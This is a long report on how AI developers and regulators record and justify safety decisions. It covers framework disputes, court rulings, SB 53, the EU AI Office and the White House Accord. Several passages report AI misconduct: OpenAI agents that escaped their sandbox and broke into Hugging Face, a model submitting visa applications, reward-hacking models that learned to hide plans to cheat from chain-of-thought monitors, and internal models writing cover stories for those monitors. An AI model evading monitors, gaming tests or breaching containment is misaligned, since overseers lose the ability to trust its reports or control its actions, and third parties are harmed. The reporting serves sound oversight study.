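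Johnston's caveat affects only one of the two routes to a Critical rating. The other, a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, does not require flaws of every severity. Much of the critics' case on that route comes from OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI wrote that agents could now "successfully attack hardened production environments", and that these agents, which nobody had told to attack Hugging Face, had found unknown vulnerabilities and built ways to exploit them.

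OpenAI could make two reasonable arguments against the rating. First, the agents used passwords and access keys that people had carelessly left on the public internet, so their targets may have been less well defended than the definition assumes. Second, the framework concerns what "a model" can do, but hundreds of agents carried out this attack, and METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. The second argument is less convincing because most of the attack came from agents running one model, and anyone who controlled that model could run many copies of it.

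OpenAI has not publicly made either argument. It did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead. On July 28 it added that it would consider the matter under the Preparedness Framework with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee once its review was complete. In the technical report, OpenAI describes both bodies and says the investigation and repairs were subject to their review, but gives no rating for the research model.

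Outsiders have to infer how OpenAI rated the research model from its statements about other models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and said it had assessed "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" as High. It did not mention the research model. On September 1, it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it evidently never rated the research model Critical. OpenAI had been willing to act on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. It has not explained why the research model, which had just broken into another company, did not meet the same test.

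OpenAI did stop work on the research model. It shut down the affected family of models by July 23, except for one version that it found and shut down on July 29. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. In practice, OpenAI did much of what the Critical rule would have required, but it was responding to an emergency, so it never had to specify what safeguards a model this capable would need before work could resume.

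The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders could still publish a rating and their reasons for it. OpenAI has since reorganised the staff who do this work, which may matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that the company moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. The article acknowledged that the move puts the analysis closer to the engineers, and that warnings can get lost in a central team. It left open whether anyone would have the standing to object the next time a model reached a critical threshold.

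#### The February dispute again

In February, OpenAI had defended itself over GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days without direction, so OpenAI could no longer use that defence for the newer models. Johnston asked Nolan where the safeguards were now.

In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its models and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The new requirement is close to what the Midas Project had asked for, but OpenAI adopted it after a break-in, not in response to the group's complaint.

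It is unclear whether OpenAI caused the incident by breaking its rule in February. The disputed clause covers "large-scale internal deployment", and the framework leaves open whether a test counts as deployment. Only a few employees used the research model, but the tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. On either reading of the clause, the incident showed that the danger it described was real, because a model with advanced cyber skills and enough persistence had got past the sandbox meant to contain it.

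### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

According to Gallagher, Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think uses more computing power for each answer, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement, but the gap still seems large enough to count as material.

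When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. This missed the point of the rule, which, as Gallagher quotes it, also depends on how well an update performs. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. If so, Google may well have kept its promise, but nobody outside the company could check.

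A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Google could settle the question by naming the underlying model and publishing the dates and results of its extra evaluations.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it works as an agent, as programming models often do.

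xAI's argument has some merit, since a programmer probably cares less about a model's honesty in conversation than about whether its code works. But a company that wanted to exempt programming models could have written the exemption into its framework a week earlier. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just below the limit at 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it would satisfy the rule only as a rate of lying. xAI alone decides whether its limit applies, and the release of Grok Code Fast 1 went ahead.

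### Published rules and no one to interpret them

These challenges all depended on documents the companies had published. The Midas Project relied on a clause in OpenAI's framework and an admission in its system card, and Anthropic's critics compared dates and phrases from the company's own documents. In most cases, though, only the company had the facts that would settle the dispute.

| Dispute | What would help to settle it | Who has it |
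|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | What the authors of the clause intended, and a reliable test of long-range autonomy | OpenAI knows the intention; it had no such test |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Whether and when Anthropic judged the added risk significant | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face incident | Any assessment of the research model against the Critical threshold | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | The underlying model, and the results of the extra evaluations | Google |
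| Grok Code Fast 1 | Whether the framework exempted programming models when xAI published it | Anyone who reads the framework |

Vague wording made the disputes harder to resolve. When a policy uses words such as "significant", "hardened" and "material", a company can choose an interpretation after it knows the consequences of each one. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a company facing an expensive pause has a strong reason to prefer an interpretation that lets it continue.

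More precise wording would help, but xAI's case suggests that it would not be enough. xAI's rule named a test and set a fixed limit, and nobody disputed the score. People argued instead about whether the rule covered the model. Unforeseen cases will arise under any rule, and someone then has to decide what the rule means, which in all five disputes was the company itself.

Gallagher would go further and no longer let companies write the rules. In accounting, an independent board writes the standards that companies must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. But the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards now. A more modest reform would let companies write their own frameworks but give an independent body the power to interpret them. OpenAI could then have asked that body in January whether its clause depended on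 autonomy, and published the answer before it released the model.

The number of accusations against a company is a poor measure of how badly it behaves. OpenAI figures in two of the five disputes partly because it published an unusually specific clause, admitted that its monitoring was inadequate and wrote a long report on its own failure. A developer with no safety framework, such as DeepSeek, cannot be accused of breaking one. Critics who only count violations give companies a reason to promise and disclose less. A fairer measure would be how each company responds when someone accuses it of breaking a specific rule. OpenAI gave a reasoned answer in February but not in July, and outsiders could not check Google's answer.

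### The disputes and the five questions

Critics could use all five rules because they were public before the decisions they governed, but their meaning was less settled. OpenAI did not explain its narrower reading of the misalignment clause until it published the system card for the model that the clause would have affected. When a company first interprets a rule on launch day, outsiders have little more protection than if it had written the rule that day.

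The evidence is most complete on how the models behaved. Between them, OpenAI and METR have published a detailed history of the Hugging Face attack, including facts that embarrass OpenAI, but almost nothing on how OpenAI applied its thresholds to the model responsible. Google has not shown the evaluations it says it carried out.

OpenAI gave reasons for its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, so critics could check them against the framework and find weaknesses. It gave no reasons for leaving the research model without a Critical rating. In a smaller omission, the technical report records that staff advised against stopping the test on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but doesn't include their reasons.

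OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group endorsed the judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The company's framework also lets the group make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. No one has said whether the group ever considered the research model's rating. Anthropic has not said who decided when Mythos Preview required a published discussion.

None of the challenges is known to have stopped or delayed a model's release. The clearest concession to critics is OpenAI's promise to reword its framework, but the new wording would confirm the company's own reading. The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's Attorney General can enforce that law, but the office would not say whether it was looking into the complaint.

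## What regulators and government testers put on record

When critics accused OpenAI of ignoring a clause in its safety framework, OpenAI decided what the clause meant. A government agency can rarely settle such a dispute itself, because people or companies harmed by its decisions can sue, and judges will expect a record explaining what it did. These rules are much older than AI, and they bind the new AI regulators only when those regulators make a decision.

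### How courts make agencies give reasons

In the United States, the central rule is that a court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, refused to let those shares count on equal terms in the new company. The SEC believed that earlier court rulings required it to refuse. The Supreme Court held that they did not, and it would not consider whether the SEC could have justified its decision in some other way.

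The SEC then reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. So a successful challenge can leave the outcome unchanged, but it still makes the agency commit to a reason that others can test and hold it to later.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), local residents sued to stop a motorway through a park in Memphis, and it was never built there. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route without a formal explanation, although Congress had forbidden such routes wherever there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The government offered sworn statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court dismissed these as rationalisations after the fact. It sent the case back so that a lower court could examine the documents the Secretary had in front of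 him when he decided, and question the officials if the documents were not enough to explain the decision.

An agency also has to explain why it rejected obvious alternatives. In 1981 the federal car safety regulator dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), because the regulator had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. Judges can notice such a gap without being experts on car safety, since they check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and explained how it led to the decision.

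Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons they are based on. The EU's courts have held that the reasons must be clear enough for the people affected to decide whether to sue, and that an institution normally cannot give its reasons for the first time in court.

OpenAI's silence about the research model that broke into Hugging Face would be hard to defend under these rules. If OpenAI were a federal agency, a court could demand whatever its Safety Advisory Group had written at the time about the Critical threshold, and an explanation drafted for the lawsuit would not be enough. But nobody can sue a company merely for giving poor reasons.

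Even when reviewing agencies, judges seldom examine whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The official reason was to help enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question before he looked for a reason. The Court rejected the explanation as contrived.

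### The files of a mature regulator

Like an AI overseer, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes decisions about products that can do great harm, using evidence that comes mostly from the manufacturer. When it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, a 2007 law requires it to publish the main documents behind the decision within 30 days. One of them is a summary of the reviewers' conclusions, which must note serious disagreements with the company or among FDA staff and explain how the agency resolved them. The file also names the employees who took part in the decision, if they consent. No AI company publishes anything comparable about a release.

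The FDA's published file on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, lets outsiders see the dispute over its approval. None of the FDA's outside advisers accepted the more favourable of the drug's two main trials as primary evidence that it worked, and the agency's own statisticians opposed approval. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it cleared a protein from the brain and officials thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. The published memos explain both sides' reasoning, so critics could challenge a specific inference by a named official. But congressional investigators later found that the record was incomplete, because the FDA had broken its own rules by failing to document many of its contacts with Biogen.

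The FDA has been more secretive about refusals, which the public usually learned about from the companies. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), most of whom worked at the FDA, compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. The releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. AI companies also summarise what government testers tell them, and they have similar reasons to be selective.

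In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters about products it had later approved. Many were already public. In September it added 89 letters about applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The FDA's public records on AI medical devices are much thinner. Most of these devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the manufacturer usually writes the public summary. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices and found that the public documents for 59 of them did not give the size of the study. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues,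 2024) examined 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, so a doctor could rarely tell whether a device had worked equally well for different groups.

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the training data and the accuracy of the results. The average score was 3.3, and it rose by less than one point after the FDA published guidelines in 2021. Manufacturers also send the FDA's reviewers confidential files, so a low score does not show that the reviewers saw too little. But it does mean outsiders have to take the reviewers' judgement on trust, much as they do with a redacted Risk Report.

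Anyone can petition the FDA to change a decision. The agency has to respond within 180 days, although it may only reply that it needs more time. Suing is harder. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors who brought it did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the rules harmed them. The FDA would probably reply to the university chemist, but a court might not hear the case.

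### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires records from AI companies but few from the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

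The state receives information that the public does not. Developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these summaries and reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of incidents, but it will combine and anonymize the information, so a reader could learn that some models had escaped their developers' control but not which developers were involved.

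Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody can use the law to stop a release. It also doesn't require the Attorney General to explain a decision not to act, so the public may never learn what the office concluded about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. That exclusion may not apply, however. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack rather than their willingness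 to deceive. But the deception must also show a "materially greater" risk of catastrophe, which the law does not define.

When KQED wrote about the incident in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed escapes of this kind. KQED noted that others could have had escapes without disclosing them. OpenAI had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, but even a compulsory report to the state would not have been public.

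In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that the company had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would close part of the gap that OpenAI's own models had exposed. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. The published wording includes monitoring and better security, but no requirement that companies tell the public what the monitors find.

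A class action may reveal more about the break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have filed the suit in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. If the case goes ahead, the claimants can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, as the Robodebt claimants did with the Australian government.

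New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and publish an annual report. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban in the final agreement. The ban would have required the state to decide whether particular models were safe enough and defend those decisions in court, whereas under the final law it will mostly collect information.

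### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body discussed here. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

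Before August, the Commission depended more on companies' cooperation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on June 1 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Claude Mythos, about two months after Anthropic launched the model. Now the Commission can order access if a company refuses.

Most of the evidence will remain confidential. Signatories of the code of practice send the AI Office Model Reports that are far more detailed than a typical system card, but the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information. Under the code, developers are expected to publish summaries of these reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the AI Office finds a report convincing and takes no action, the public may see neither the evidence nor the office's opinion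 of it.

A formal decision would leave a much better record. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission must then give reasons under Article 296, and the developer can ask the EU's courts to review them. Outsiders may have to wait some time for the first such decision. Under the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms, the Commission took almost two years from opening its case against the social network X to imposing its first fine.

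An outsider who thinks a model is dangerous has one promising route, the scientific panel of independent experts set up under the AI Act. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The university chemist could take her results to a panel member. The alert would have to give reasons, and the Commission could then investigate with its full powers, but the law doesn't require it to. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also submit a complaint.

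### What the government testers can decide

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and AISI is part of Britain's technology department. Both test leading companies' unreleased models with the companies' permission, but neither is a regulator and neither can block a release. If AISI found a model alarming and the developer released it anyway, a court would have no government decision to review.

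CAISI has published most freely where it needed no company's permission. In September 2025 it released a long comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including scores on 19 benchmarks. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and the Commerce Department had an interest in showing that American ones were better. By contrast, the public learned about the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent largely through OpenAI.

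The US government has since expanded its role. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Newsday. Three months later, the government still had not published the framework for these reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what officials look for or what they do if they find it. If a company truthfully announced that the government had reviewed its model, customers couldn't judge how much the review meant.

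A government can have good reasons to announce a conclusion without its evidence. On December 3 the White House repeated its view that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Publishing the details could help attackers, but confidential review by an independent body would work here too.

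AISI publishes more under its own name, including accounts of the setup error in its December test of OpenAI's models and of its own part in the Mythos 5 incident. AISI wrote the incident account about its own actions, so it is open to the same doubt as OpenAI's reports about itself.

Freedom of information laws in both countries let anyone request official records from the government testers and appeal if the government refuses, a right the public doesn't have against companies. Exemptions for national security and commercial secrets probably cover much of the most useful material, but the government has to state which exemption it relies on.

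### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The courts have examined one government decision about an AI developer in unusual detail. The decision arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree, and it did not.

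The government first announced its decision on social media. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The legal documents came later and were narrower. Two letters dated March 3 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. When Wiley wrote, nobody had issued government-wide instructions to carry out Trump's post. A contractor relying on Hegseth's post would have thought it had to cut all ties with Anthropic, but the designation that later survived in court restricts only the military's use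 of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

It was the first time the government had applied such a designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the written determination, also dated March 3, until March 19. It therefore had to sue before seeing the full reasons. The document's date matters because, under *Chenery*, reasons that officials wrote after the lawsuit began could not have supported the decision.

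#### Two courts and two laws

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Part of her reasoning, quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear that the company might sabotage its software. She compared the official reason with what officials did, much as the Supreme Court had in the census case.

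Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It found "ample support" for the designation, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk.

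The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the appeals court applied, covers manipulation by "any person". That term includes an American supplier that openly insists on its contract terms, which would be hard to describe as an adversary.

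The 2018 law requires officials to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The judges pressed both sides on this at the hearing in May. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reported that they also asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified the designation. If nobody can fully check what a model will do, a customer has some reason to worry about who controls it. But that would apply to any leading developer's model, so opacity alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

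Anthropic had argued in Washington, too, that the designation was unconstitutional, so the judges probably disagreed about more than the wording of two laws. Lin gave great weight to the Pentagon's conduct, while the appeals court's majority was satisfied that the evidence supported the stated risk. Both could be right on the facts, since officials can have adequate evidence of a risk and still act mainly to punish a critic. In that case, written reasons might not keep overseers honest, because a well-supported record could protect a decision that officials made for a bad motive.

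Outsiders still have a far better record of this dispute than of any AI release. The legal grounds, the identity of the deciding official, the judges' reasons and the existence of a dissent are public. The appeals court's opinion lists 16 outside briefs, 15 supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. One of the 15 came from employees of OpenAI and Google. After the ruling, the technology trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

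But the process was slow for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, although it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, more than eight months after the designation.

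### The White House Accord

The US government's main agreement with AI companies on safety has no legal force. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

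Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce them, according to Duball. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement could still have some effect, because journalists and investors can check whether companies keep the public promises made by six chief executives and company leaders, and companies may not want to be the first to break one.

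*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the standards must be in place, and the agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

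The auditors will report to the board committee. None of the commitments that Mascellino and Stan describe requires a company to publish the findings, or even to reveal that an auditor had found a serious problem. A company could meet every deadline while the public learned only that it had hired an auditor. It could also choose to disclose more, as Anthropic has by letting METR publish its own analysis.

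The Accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and that an auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out. The criticism is still sound, and Brundage and colleagues had proposed remedies for the same problems in January. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties and state what they left out, but this would help outsiders only if they could read the reports.

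The task force keeps rather informal records. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that its first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It formally adopted its charter only afterwards, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The White House then announced the December deadlines through a social media account. To impose such duties by law, an agency would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones.

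### Who can challenge the record

| Body or decision | Rule stated beforehand? | Evidence shown? | Reasons given? | Decider named? | Can an outsider change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | Yes, in law and guidance | Much of it, after approval | Yes, including serious disagreements | Yes, with staff consent | By petition; in court only if the decision harms them |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Company reports, with cuts; incident reports stay with the state | No duty to explain inaction | The Attorney General | They can report a concern, but cannot force a ruling |
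| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Company safety policies and an annual state report | No release decisions to explain | The Attorney General and a new state office | No power over a release |
| EU AI Office | Yes, in the AI Act and the code of practice | Mostly confidential | Yes, for formal decisions | The European Commission | Experts can send an alert; affected companies can sue |
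| CAISI and federal vetting | Vetting framework still unpublished in September 2026 | Some of CAISI's tests | For some test findings | The agency, but it does not decide on releases | No |
| AISI | No rule for releases | Often, in its own reports | For its test findings | The institute, but it does not decide on releases | No |
| Pentagon designation | Yes, in two laws | Partly, through the courts | Yes, though Anthropic received them late | The Defense Secretary | Anthropic overturned one designation and lost on the other |
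| White House Accord | In broad terms; minimum standards due in January 2027 | No promise to publish audits | No duty to give any | Company boards oversee the results | No |

The strongest rights in the last column belong mostly to companies. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the designation damaged its business. If a regulator wrongly decided that a dangerous model was safe, the developer would have no reason to complain, and people who faced a small extra risk of a cyberattack might not be able to show the kind of harm a court requires. Regulators therefore have more reason to document a decision to restrict a model than a decision to leave it alone.

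American law makes that imbalance worse. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs not approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The prisoners at least received a written refusal, but under SB 53, someone who reports a dangerous model to California has no right to one.

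## Whether written reasons stay honest when they are watched

An agency that expects a judge to read its reasons has a motive to think carefully, but also to write whatever the judge is likely to accept. A decision record is useful to outsiders only if it includes the evidence and doubts that the deciders knew about. If readers reward reassuring records, an overseer can respond by making better decisions or by leaving out the doubts, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it did. Researchers have studied this problem in AI models and in a committee whose members learned that their staff had been keeping transcripts of their private meetings.

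### Training against a monitor

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment on models in 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for instance by making the tests pass without writing working code. A second model read its chain of thought and flagged plans to cheat. The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged it. Mild pressure of this kind could reduce cheating, but stronger pressure taught the model to keep cheating without revealing its intent in the chain of thought, so the monitor missed much of the misbehaviour.

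Penalizing a model for writing down its plans to cheat can teach it to hide them. Suppose a model earns one point for passing the tests and loses half a point if a monitor reads a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. On a problem it can't solve, it earns nothing by being honest, half a point by cheating openly and a full point by cheating without mentioning the plan. Training reinforces whatever earns the most points. The monitor raises fewer alarms whether the model stops cheating or just stops writing about it, so a developer who counted only alarms would think the training had worked.

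Developers can also weaken monitoring unintentionally, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for preserving details that only a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested a remedy that concentrates training on the least informative chains of thought. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to get past any particular one. It worked even in models that researchers had deliberately damaged by training them against a monitor. This suggests that rewarding text for looking innocent causes the harm, and that developers can safely train the chain of thought in some other ways.

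There are signs of the same problem outside such experiments. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), sources said in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for their monitors. A cover story is worse than missing reasoning, which can at least make a reader suspicious. But the sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens or whether training against monitors caused it.

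A monitor can compare a model's reasoning with its behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) treats actions, outputs and other evidence as ways to tell what a system is doing. Judges made a similar comparison in the census case.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence about people comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from a congressman, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended the policy to future meetings, with a five-year delay.

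Greenspan had resisted publication. He told Congress that members tested half-formed ideas on one another and often changed their minds, and that publication might reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". A company might raise the same objection about candour to publishing its safety committee's minutes. Researchers could test the objection at the Federal Reserve because they had nearly complete transcripts from before and after members learned that the public would read them.

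Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. Formal votes were nearly always unanimous, so they looked at whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal during the discussion or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. Members voiced less disagreement after 1993. An earlier version with the same title (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found that publication also affected what members said about the likely direction of future policy.

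Comparing the years before and after a change can mislead, because other things change too. For example, the economy might have given members less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing members with one another as well as over time. They reasoned that publicity should affect newcomers more than experienced members, because newcomers have more of a reputation to build, whereas a change in the economy should affect everyone at a meeting.

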